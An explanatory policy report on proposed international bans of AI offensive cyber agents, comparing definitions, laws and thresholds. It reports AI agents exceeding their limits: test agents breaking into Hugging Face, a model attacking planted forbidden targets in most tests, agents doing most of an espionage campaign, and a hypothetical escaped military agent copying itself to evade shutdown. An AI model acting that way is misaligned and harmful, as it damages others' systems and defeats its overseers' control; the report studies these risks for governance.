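# Banning AI-enabled cyber offence, and defining the uncontrolled offensive cyber agent

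## Cyberattacks, AI agents and the proposed red line

An offensive cyber agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can break into, damage or disrupt computer systems by taking many steps towards a goal without a human choosing each one. Since 2024, groups of scientists and campaigners have asked governments to prohibit some of these agents by international agreement, as treaties prohibit biological and chemical weapons. The best-known version of the proposal would forbid the "uncontrolled release" of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, fuel, hospitals and finance whose failure would endanger a population. Governments have not adopted it, and people who accept the danger are divided over whether a ban is the right response.

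### How an intrusion works

Most intrusions follow the same basic steps. The attackers find a way in, often with a stolen password, a message that fools an employee, or a flaw in a program that faces the internet. The first computer they reach is rarely the one they want, so they look for other machines, collect more passwords and try to get administrator rights. Once they reach their target, spies copy files, criminals encrypt them and demand payment for the key (ransomware), and saboteurs shut systems down. A serious operation can take months, and most of the skilled labour goes into the preparation.

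A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's makers did not intend. An exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is the corrected software that closes it. Much of defence therefore depends on installing patches quickly. After somebody discovers a flaw and the vendor writes a patch, thousands of organisations have to install it. A large bank may do this in days, but a small water utility may take months or never do it, and attackers take advantage of the delay. A zero-day vulnerability is one unknown to anybody who could fix it, so no patch exists. Defenders look for the same flaws as attackers, with much the same techniques. Companies pay for penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before attackers do.

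Infrastructure operators usually run an office network and an industrial network. The office network carries email, billing and files. The industrial network, which engineers call operational technology, connects the sensors and controllers that run valves, pumps and turbines, so a wrong command there has physical effects. Its equipment may be decades old, and operators often put off patches because installing them means stopping the plant. The industrial network is still the harder target, because careful operators keep it separate from the office network, and to do precise damage an attacker needs to understand the particular installation as well as its computers.

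An attacker may be able to disrupt infrastructure without reaching the operational technology that runs it. On 7 May 2021 a criminal group's ransomware struck the business network of Colonial Pipeline, whose line carries close to half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, to keep the infection from spreading to its operational technology. In a joint advisory that month, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI reported no indication that the ransomware had directly affected those systems. The pipeline began to restart five days later, after panic buying had emptied filling stations across the south-east. The bar for "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure" can therefore be much lower than the phrase suggests, because an attack on a business network can be enough if operators no longer trust their own systems.

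### Programs that spread further than their authors meant

Attackers were losing control of their code long before language models could run commands. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, on the early internet. Within a day it had reached thousands of computers, usually estimated at about a tenth of those online. It copied itself repeatedly onto the same computers until they became unusable, which Morris does not seem to have intended.

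Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged the centrifuges of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. The worm also infected computers unrelated to enrichment in several other countries. It contained checks that kept the destructive part dormant on any equipment other than the intended kind, and it did little harm in those countries.

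NotPetya had no comparable restraint. The US and British governments attribute this 2017 program to Russia's military, which aimed it at Ukraine. Within hours it had disabled much of the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and a White House estimate put the total damage at about $10 billion. It also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. Its developers probably didn't plan to damage Russian companies, though outsiders cannot know what they expected.

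All of these were fixed programs that followed their code on networks their authors had not fully mapped. Loss of control is therefore an old problem in cyber operations, and a special rule for AI agents needs to be justified by something that agents add.

### What an agent adds, and who can switch it off

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser. Given a goal, it issues a command, uses the result to choose the next one, and can repeat this cycle thousands of times. Ordinary malware fails when it meets a situation its author didn't foresee, and once defenders have analysed one copy, they can often block the others. Human intruders adapt, but skilled ones are few, and each can work on only a limited number of networks at a time.

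An AI agent can adapt like a human attacker and be copied as easily as other software. It can change its approach when a step fails, write new code for the machine it has reached, and run in as many copies as its operator can pay for. In September 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected a probably state-sponsored espionage campaign in which agents did most of the tactical work. Adaptability also makes an agent harder to control, because its operator gives it a goal and some tools and learns only afterwards what steps it took. The author of a worm can at least read the finished code and work out what it will do.

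In one respect, though, an agent is easier to stop than a worm. The Morris worm needed only the machines it infected, but a powerful agent needs a large model running on expensive hardware, and whoever controls that hardware can cut the agent off. Who controls it depends on how the developer made the model available.

Some developers keep a model on their own servers and sell access through an interface, so customers can send requests and receive answers without holding the model itself. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, close accounts, reserve certain abilities for vetted customers, or withdraw the model. These controls are imperfect because users disguise their purposes and open new accounts, but the developer can still act if it discovers a dangerous ability after launch. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, which are the numbers produced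 by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download them, run the model on private hardware, and retrain it until it no longer refuses anything. Defenders also benefit, because they can study the model and use it inside networks from which no data may leave. But nobody can recall published parameters, so a developer that later discovers a dangerous ability can only issue a warning. Theft of a hosted model's parameters would leave its developer in the same position.

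### From the Beijing statement to the Global Call

An international prohibition was proposed before most of the agents it would cover existed. In March 2024, senior AI scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines. One is that no AI system should be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses ...". The others deal with systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help to design weapons of mass destruction, or mislead their designers and regulators. The cyberattack line sets its threshold by financial loss and does not mention infrastructure. It applies to what a system can do, whether or not anyone has released it. The scientists wanted developers to be responsible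 for showing that their systems would not cross the lines, and governments to register large models and training runs and make market access depend on compliance.

Governments and companies then adopted a milder form of the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union committed to identifying risk thresholds that the most advanced models must not cross without effective mitigation, and companies also signed voluntary commitments. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that accompanied the next and much larger effort, describes these commitments.

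That effort was the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two civil society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched it on 22 September 2025, around the opening of the UN General Assembly's 80th session. In four short paragraphs, it urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". It does not mention cyberattacks or specify any red lines.

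More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations signed at the launch. By late July 2026, the campaign's website listed over 300 people and over 90 organisations. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Such a rule would bind some of the signatories: OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton, and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models and signed as an organisation.

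The cyber proposal appears in the answers to frequently asked questions on the same site, as one example among several. It would prohibit "the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". By July 2026 the organisers had added that this covers three things "at minimum":

- mass social engineering, meaning attacks that deceive people in order to get past their machines, where AI puts the attack within a novice's reach and the aim is to harvest login details at scale;
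- attacks on well-defended critical infrastructure that an AI carries through on its own across the "full kill-chain", from the first reconnaissance to the final effect;
- finding and exploiting zero-day vulnerabilities at a rate that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles".

It is odd to group phishing by novices with an unaided attack on a well-defended power grid. The phishing is a nuisance that every large company already deals with, even if AI produces far more of it, while the attack on the grid would be a national emergency.

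However, the organisers warn that their examples are not meant to endorse any specific red line. They believe the exact definitions have to come from talks between scientists and diplomats. The cyber example is therefore not intended as a draft treaty clause, but it is still the most detailed wording that a campaign of this size has put forward, so it is worth examining closely.

The campaign uses "red line" for a specific prohibition on an AI use or behaviour too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The OECD post explains that a red line on a use restricts what people may do with a system, so nobody may deploy one for mass surveillance, for example, even if it is capable of it. When the red line is on a behaviour, the system must be designed never to do the prohibited thing, even on instruction, and its developer must demonstrate this before deployment. The post acknowledges that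 developers probably can't do so for many current systems built on language models. The Call's organisers list their cyber example under behaviours, although releasing an agent is something a developer does.

### What governments did about it

The Call asked for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, but the steps its organisers describe on their website would have led only to the start of treaty talks by then. They hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva would produce a list of clear, verifiable red lines in July. By the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them.

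Even that looked out of reach as December began. The organisers' own record of progress consists mostly of meetings, including contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in five countries within six months. They report that the same six areas of risk, including offensive cyber capabilities, came up independently at every workshop. This is mild evidence that experts who attend workshops on red lines agree on the broad areas of risk. The record includes a gathering in Delhi during the India summit, but no endorsement by states.

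The Global Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July with delegations from 163 countries. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines there as one of four priorities. The co-chairs' summary seems to have focused on other topics. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists its recurring themes as unequal access to AI, capacity, human rights, children and cooperation.

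In September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, also called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). The United States and China, the two countries whose consent would matter most, were moving apart in public. At the Security Council that month, the American delegate flatly opposed global governance of AI development, while the Chinese side called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to the Russian trade outlet CNews (2026, *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*).

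In late November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General Guterres asked member states there to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks and described existing protections as fragmented, according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The day after the summit, he asked the Security Council for "common baselines for frontier AI systems", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His call to begin talks implies that states had not yet agreed on a framework.

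Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* calls the Bridgetown text a political appeal and finds no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. It also reports the summit's most concrete exchange on cyber agents, in which Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in her country and that her government needs an emergency switch.

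Two other texts were circulating that month. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. In New York, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian-drafted resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's release, gives 47 abstentions, while Russian reports give 42. The draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and explicitly excludes military applications, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.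 The plenary was to consider it in December. The Bridgetown summit had also left military AI aside. This is a large gap for a cyber red line, because armed forces and intelligence services have strong reasons to build such agents and the means to do it.

### Four positions

There is no agreed text, and views on what governments should do fall into four camps. The first would ban anyone, including states, from building or deploying fully autonomous offensive cyber agents. The second would ban certain uses, placing targets such as hospitals and power grids off limits and requiring a human decision before an agent does serious damage. The third would keep the capability legal but control access, giving it to vetted defenders earlier, or in a stronger form, than to everyone else. The fourth would keep offensive agents lawful, arguing that existing law already forbids criminal and aggressive uses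 and that states and security testers need the same tools for defence, intelligence and deterrence.

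## What counts as an uncontrolled offensive cyber agent

"Release" can mean making a model available to other people, as a developer does, or setting a program loose, as Robert Morris did with his worm. The Call's cyber example, a ban on the "uncontrolled release" of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, most naturally refers to the first. On that reading, an uncontrolled release means making an agent or model available with no lasting way to limit who uses it or for what. An uncontrolled agent, by contrast, is a running agent that its operator cannot reliably stop or keep within its assigned scope.

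An uncontrolled release can occur without a loss of control over the agent, and vice versa. Publishing the parameters of a model that is good at hacking would be an uncontrolled release, even if every copy obeyed the person running it. An agent can also escape its developer's control before anyone outside the company has access to it. This is roughly what happened in 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the model involved as unreleased, so a ban on uncontrolled release would not have applied to it.

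The Call organisers' web page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, lists a separate example that comes closer. Its "termination principle" is that nobody should develop an AI system that people cannot shut down at once if they lose meaningful control of it. This covers stopping an agent but not keeping it within its scope. An agent that halts promptly when its operator tells it to may already have broken into someone else's network.

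### Five conditions

An uncontrolled offensive cyber agent in the fullest sense would be autonomous, have an offensive function, be able to disrupt infrastructure, be out of its operator's control, and be available without restriction. Evaluators can measure each of these properties to some extent, but each has an unclear boundary that treaty drafters would have to settle.

**Autonomy.** A common measure is the length of the tasks that a system can finish alone, in hours of a human expert's time. Another is the share of the work that it does without a person, which was 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But neither number shows whether the human part mattered. An operator who makes one decision in a hundred may be choosing every victim, while another may approve every command without reading it. *Autonomous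 Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test, under which a weapon is autonomous if it picks its targets from a permitted set and chooses its own actions, with no person approving each engagement in real time. An investigator could check this from good logs, but the test also counts some old-fashioned worms as autonomous.

**Offensive function.** Access is unauthorised only if the owner hasn't agreed to it, and nobody can establish that by inspecting the program. Developers can measure skill, for example by giving a model known flaws and counting how many it turns into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on one such benchmark, but that score doesn't show whether attackers or defenders will use the model. A drafter could define offensive function by actions instead. Nayak and colleagues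 list five: exploiting a flaw, keeping access, stealing data, disrupting and destroying. Penetration testers routinely exploit flaws with the client's permission, and sometimes keep access or copy data to demonstrate a weakness, but they rarely have reason to destroy the client's systems. A rule confined to disruption and destruction would therefore exempt most of them, but it would also exclude espionage.

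**Capacity to disrupt infrastructure.** This depends on the target as much as on the agent, since an agent that fails against a national grid operator may still shut down a small water utility. Evaluators can test agents on a cyber range, a simulated network, but the results hold only for similar networks. A test that covers only industrial controllers would also miss an attack like the one on Colonial Pipeline, which hit the company's business systems. Legislators have preferred thresholds based on deaths and dollar losses, which are definite but can only be forecast before an attack.

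**Lack of control.** Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of "loss of control" and found no agreement. The International AI Safety Report uses the term for situations with no clear way of regaining control, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require that. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees. A deviation does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. On this scale, an agent that breaks into one company and does limited damage counts as a deviation. A cyber ban would have to apply at that level or a little above it, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a strict loss of control.

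Evaluators can measure how often an agent leaves its scope by planting forbidden targets around a hard task. When OpenAI did this, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, went after them in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra did so in none. Evaluators can also time how long it takes to halt every copy of an agent. Both tests are useful, but a treaty would need a pass mark, and an agent that never leaves its scope in a simulation might still do so in use.

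**Release.** California's 2025 AI law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has a workable definition of making a model available. To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. "Uncontrolled" is harder to define. Publishing a model's parameters clearly makes it uncontrolled, but when users reach it through a company's servers, control is a matter of degree. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. Other filters and monitors also screen requests, but some will presumably get past every safeguard, and a drafter would have to decide how many are too many. A military agent that a state keeps for itself is never released in the sense of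 being made available to a third party, however far it spreads.

### The Call's three minimum items

The three things that the Call's example covers "at minimum" do little to settle these questions, because they are different kinds of thing.

Mass social engineering that novices can carry out is a use of AI and doesn't require an autonomous agent. The item covers "AI-assisted" attacks, so the AI might only write convincing emails. Researchers could test whether a model enables such attacks by giving one group of beginners the model and another group only a search engine. But almost any model that writes well would help beginners with phishing, so a ban at this level would cover ordinary chatbots.

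The capability to attack hardened infrastructure unaided is closest to what most people would understand by "cyberoffensive agent". A developer can also test for it before release, although someone would first have to define "hardened".

An agent falls under the zero-day item if it finds and exploits new flaws faster than defenders patch them. The same agent could therefore be illegal one year and legal the next because patching had improved, which its developer can't control. It is also unclear whose patching counts. An agent that needs five days to find and exploit a flaw might be slower than a large bank's patching but much faster than a small utility's. Defenders who use AI to search for flaws may also overwhelm the patching process without attacking anybody. The item requires an agent to exploit flaws as well as find them, but security researchers often build a working exploit to confirm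 that a flaw is real.

None of the three items mentions release or loss of control, the two ideas that the word "uncontrolled" brings to mind.

### Definitions already in use

Policy researchers coined the term highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) for an AI that could run a whole cyber campaign against well-defended networks, for weeks or longer, without human supervision. They set the minimum for a HACCA using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, which sorts cyber operations into five levels of operational capacity based on their people and money. Level 1 is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000. Level 2 is a lone professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. Level 3 is a criminal syndicate's operation, with up to ten people and $1 million. Level 4 is a leading state's standard operation, with up to 100 people and $10 million. Level 5 is a top-priority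 operation by one of the most capable states, with up to 1,000 people and $1 billion.

A HACCA must have at least the capability of a level 3 attacker, which its proponents describe as about ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. They put the Colonial Pipeline attack at this level. The scale helps because it compares an agent with attackers defenders already know. But AI skills are uneven, so an agent might find flaws as well as a state's specialists and then fail at something an amateur can do. The definition also requires skills that have little to do with disruption, such as acquiring computing power and evading shutdown. Read strictly, it would exclude an agent that could black out a city but needed its operator's servers to do it.

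Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, define a MAICA as a fully autonomous AI agent that plans and executes cyber operations for a military. They expect states to aim MAICAs at electricity, fuel and water, because threats to those services give the greatest leverage over an opponent, and they fear that operators will lose control of them. The definition requires neither these targets nor a loss of control. They found no public evidence in 2025 that anyone had deployed a MAICA.

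Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets an internal threshold for cybersecurity called Critical. A model reaches it if it can, without human help, find zero-day vulnerabilities "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. The lower High level covers models that can build zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, as well as models that can only "meaningfully assist" with stealthy intrusions meant to have real-world effects.

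A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the Critical threshold "extremely high" and the High one vague. Less than seventeen months after the date on that version of the framework, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) records that earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had only reached High. The evidence for Astra included attacks it had developed on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI therefore counted this kind of software as "critical systems", a term some readers might take to mean infrastructure such as power stations. The company grades its own models and can change the test, and by August 2026 it was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios.

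A model can also reach the level and still be released with controls. OpenAI released Astra two days after the announcement, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had "ever broadly deployed". The release included safeguards, and only selected testers could use the model's advanced cyber abilities.

California's SB 53 is the only enacted law among these texts. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving one of several kinds of conduct. These include a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and evading the control of the developer or user. AGORA's copy of the law is unofficial, but a California State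 Assembly bill analysis gives the cyberattack clause in the same words. The law's list of definitions includes neither "cyberattack" nor "meaningful". The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which presumably includes the use of American military agents. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and developers must report serious incidents, but the law doesn't ban any of the listed conduct.

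SB 1047, the earlier Californian bill, went further. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) would have forbidden a developer to make a model publicly available, or to use it for much beyond training and testing, if this posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The infrastructure clause didn't require autonomy, since it covered attacks for which the model only gave "precise instructions" as well as those it carried out. A separate clause covered serious crimes that a model committed with "limited human oversight". SB 53's "no meaningful human oversight" is narrower, since a person who approves a few steps of an attack might provide oversight that is limited but still meaningful.

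The bill would also have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of copies they controlled. A developer of an open-weight model could have complied while thousands of copies ran elsewhere. According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so its wording is now only a precedent for drafters.

| Definition | Autonomy | Capability or harm | Loss of control | Release | Whom it covers |
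|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Call's cyber example | Implied by "agents", explicit in one item | Can disrupt critical infrastructure | Not required | Uncontrolled release | Anyone |
| HACCA | Runs a whole campaign unsupervised | RAND level 3 or above | Possible result | Not required | Anyone |
| Dubber and Lazar's MAICA | Full | Plans and executes cyber operations | Possible result | Not required | States |
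| Nayak and colleagues' autonomous cyber weapon | No approval of each engagement | From exploiting a flaw to destroying systems | Scored separately | Not required | States |
| OpenAI's Critical level | No human help, or only a broad goal | Zero-day exploits in many hardened systems, or novel attacks on hardened targets | Not required | Not required | OpenAI's models |
| SB 53, cyber clause | No meaningful human oversight | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Separate clause | Not required | Developers using over 10²⁶ training operations |
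| SB 1047, infrastructure clause (vetoed) | Not required | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Not required | Barred if the risk is unreasonable | Developers of models above size and cost thresholds |

Only the Call's example and SB 1047 focus on release, and neither requires loss of control. The definitions that cover autonomy mostly don't address who can obtain the agent.

### A formula for human control

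Nayak and colleagues try to turn control into a number. Their Meaningful Human Control function rates a cyber weapon from 0 to 1 on five things: how well the state deploying it understands it (U), how far that state can predict its targets (P), whether an operator can override it (O), how much time there is to intervene (T), and whether outsiders can audit its actions afterwards (A). The score is a weighted average:

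MHC = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

They rate NotPetya, the 2017 program that spread far beyond Ukraine, at 0.20 for understanding, 0.15 for prediction, 0.29 for override, 0.20 for time and 0.35 for audit. The weighted ratings are 0.050, 0.0375, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.035, which add up to about 0.23.

The pass mark depends on the target. Nayak and colleagues define it as 0.70π + 0.30(1 − 1/R), where π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian and R is the minimum acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm, which they set at 15. The pass mark is 0.875 when π is 0.85, and 0.98 for a wholly civilian target such as a hospital. NotPetya fails by a huge margin. The other ten state-attributed operations in the sample also fail, and the best of them scores 0.66. A hypothetical, well-governed defensive system scores 0.91, which is enough for mixed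 targets but not for wholly civilian ones.

Nayak and colleagues call the weights illustrative and say that they did not fit them to data. Override has the largest weight, 0.30, because the EU's AI Act and the Red Cross both stress the ability to stop a system, but neither source implies 0.30 rather than 0.20 or 0.50. The ratio of 15 is also their own choice, and no court has adopted it. They do show that the imaginary system ranks first under every set of weights, because its lowest rating on any of the five dimensions is 0.85 and the highest for any real operation is 0.70.

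The averaging is a bigger problem. A system that gets perfect marks for everything except override, and zero for override because nobody can stop it, scores 0.70. If π is 0.6, the threshold is also 0.70, so this unstoppable weapon meets the threshold against a target that is more likely than not to be civilian. Nayak and colleagues recognise this weakness and say that users must also check each dimension against its own minimum. But any system that meets all five minimums also meets the overall threshold, so the weighted sum adds nothing.

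The ratings are also unreliable. On the paper's scale, a weapon that can't be aborted should get zero for override. The paper describes NotPetya as having no built-in abort, yet rates it 0.29. A zero would lower NotPetya's total to about 0.14. Nayak and colleagues assign the lowest rating where public reports give no information. They call this a bias against their finding that no real operation passes, but it favours that finding because low ratings make operations fail. As a check, they had three separate instances of a language model rate all the cases. The raters agreed closely and failed every real operation, but they also failed the imaginary system, scoring it 0.80 to 0.82, below the threshold of π = 0.85. The function is therefore decent evidence that past state operations were badly controlled, but it does little to show that any autonomous weapon could pass. A treaty could leave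 out the weights and use the five dimensions as a checklist, with a minimum for each.

### Six test cases

The conditions are easier to judge against real systems. Five of the cases below are real, and the sixth is a hypothetical open-weight model that could attack defended infrastructure unaided once somebody connected it to tools. Criminals have also adopted Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks.

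| Case | Autonomous | Offensive | Can disrupt infrastructure | Out of control | Released without control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Partly: spread unaided, but with fixed code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Set loose, never offered to users |
| Cobalt Strike | No | Yes | In skilled hands | No | Sold commercially, but criminals have copies |
| Commercial AI penetration tester | Largely | Yes, with permission | Varies by product | Not normally | No |
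| 2025 espionage campaign | Mostly | Yes | Not shown | No | No, the model was hosted |
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Yes | No |
| Capable open-weight model | Yes, with tools | If the user wants | Yes, by assumption | Not necessarily | Yes |

None of the six meets all five conditions, so a ban that required all of them would be close to useless.

A ban on uncontrolled agents and uncontrolled release should cover the open-weight model and the Hugging Face break-in. It should probably cover NotPetya too, because a future agent that spread like NotPetya is much of what campaigners fear. It should not cover Cobalt Strike or the penetration tester. The espionage campaign is harder to classify because, although it was a serious abuse, the agents were working for the people who directed them, and Anthropic could cut off access. The screening of customers and their requests failed,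 so a ban on certain uses fits the case better than a ban on uncontrolled agents.

Measured against that list, the existing definitions do poorly:

| Definition or draft | Cases covered | Cases possibly covered |
|---|---|---|
| The Call's cyber example | Open-weight model | None |
| HACCA | None | Open-weight model |
| MAICA | None | None |
| Autonomous cyber weapon | NotPetya | Espionage campaign |
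| Critical level, if every developer used it | Open-weight model | AI penetration tester |
| SB 53, cyber and control clauses | None | Open-weight model, Hugging Face break-in |
| SB 1047, infrastructure clause | None | Open-weight model |
| Two-clause draft (below) | NotPetya, Hugging Face break-in, open-weight model | A penetration tester that strays |

The Hugging Face row describes the one clear case of AI agents leaving their operator's control, and none of the existing definitions clearly covers it. SB 53 comes closest because the conduct fits, but the law would apply only if harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage was a foreseeable risk, and nobody has reported anything close to that. OpenAI's Critical level does not cover the case either, because Astra, the first model the company placed at that level, was not involved. A capability threshold that high would have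 excluded agents that could already break into another company.

A draft with two separate clauses does better:

- *Release clause.* Nobody may make available, without lasting means of limiting its use, an AI model or agent that can attack defended critical infrastructure without human help.
- *Operating clause.* Nobody may run a program that chooses its own targets for intrusion on a connected network unless they can hold it to its assigned scope and stop every copy.

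The release clause covers the open-weight model. The operating clause covers the Hugging Face break-in and, because its wording includes "program", NotPetya. Neither clause covers Cobalt Strike, because a person chooses its targets. A penetration-testing company can comply by keeping its agent on the client's systems. But one mistake could put the company in breach, so the clause would need some allowance for small, quickly corrected errors.

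The operating clause is easy to apply after an agent has escaped but much harder to apply before. OpenAI presumably thought its test environment was adequate. A regulator would need to require tests in advance, such as planted targets and shutdown drills, ideally run by someone other than the developer. Such tests might have helped in OpenAI's case. OpenAI believes the safeguards already in its products would have prevented the break-in, which suggests that the agents under test had less protection than ordinary customers' agents.

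The release clause depends on the word "defended". If it means RAND level 3, the clause leaves poorly protected utilities exposed to weaker agents that anyone may publish. A lower threshold would protect those utilities, but it would also cover many models and tools that defenders use, some of which are already public. Testing only the published version of a model would miss what it can do after users retrain it and connect it to better tools. SB 1047 addressed this by requiring developers to consider modified copies too. A release clause would need a similar provision, with a margin for future improvements. That margin would inevitably restrict some models that would never have become dangerous.

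## The case for a ban on the whole category

A rule against releasing offensive agents, or losing control of them, still allows a state to build one and keep it ready. A ban on the whole category would prohibit states from making, keeping or transferring fully autonomous offensive agents, whatever safeguards they promised, as the Biological Weapons Convention does for weaponised anthrax.

The case for banning the whole category is that some weapons are dangerous to own as well as to use. They can be stolen, released by accident or used in a panic, and those that spread by themselves may harm more than the owner's enemies. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, recounts how the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons but not their development or storage, so many countries kept offensive programmes. If a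 rule limited only how states use cyber agents, each state might likewise build them to deter the others.

### Why states might build agents they cannot recall

Dubber and Lazar set out in detail how a military agent could cause a catastrophe. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI tools can already do almost every part of a cyberattack. In 2025 they could not yet reliably plan and finish a whole operation alone, but Dubber and Lazar regard that as an engineering problem.
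2. States will aim such agents at infrastructure to coerce their rivals. A small state might also want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that retaliates even after an enemy has destroyed the government.
3. Rivalry will push governments to field these agents before testing them properly.
4. A poorly tested agent may escape, either from the laboratory or during an operation.
5. An escaped agent can copy itself to other machines, and defenders cannot be sure they have stopped it until they find every copy.

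The last step of the argument distinguishes these agents from other autonomous weapons. A rogue tank or drone soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, or breaks down, so Dubber and Lazar compare it to an industrial accident. Software doesn't depend on resupply in this way. They accept that a model in a single data centre is as fragile as any drone, and that it becomes a catastrophe only once it has spread.

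Some of these steps are better supported than others. The fourth has since happened on a small scale, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The second is weaker than it looks. States do threaten infrastructure, but a state that threatens a rival's power grid usually wants concessions, and it has little to offer in return if it cannot call off the attack. It therefore has a reason to keep a person in charge. The dead hand is an exception because it has to work without a person in charge, although it deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it.

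The fifth step depends on hardware, since few of the machines an agent reached could run a capable model. Dubber and Lazar answer that many machines could each run a part. They admit that this would be slow and unreliable today, but expect well-funded states to manage it within a few years. They also point to thefts in which hundreds of gigabytes left company networks before anybody noticed. These show that a large model could be moved unnoticed, but running it unnoticed is harder because it ties up expensive processors that somebody else is paying for.

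Dubber and Lazar still do not want a ban. They call the development of these agents inevitable and recommend preparing for it. They say governments should avoid leaking their tools or giving them to proxy groups, and should fund ways to detect and disable a rogue agent. Researchers should weigh the risks before publishing capable models. Infrastructure operators should divide up their networks and keep manual controls and paper records, so that they can keep operating if they no longer trust their computers.

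Opponents of a ban reject it because cyber weapons are cheap, deniable and especially attractive to weaker states. Inspection is also difficult, since showing an inspector a secret exploit makes it worthless. Code leaks and spreads more easily than uranium, and criminals and rogue states, the actors most willing to take risks, would ignore the rule. A ban might even make defenders complacent.

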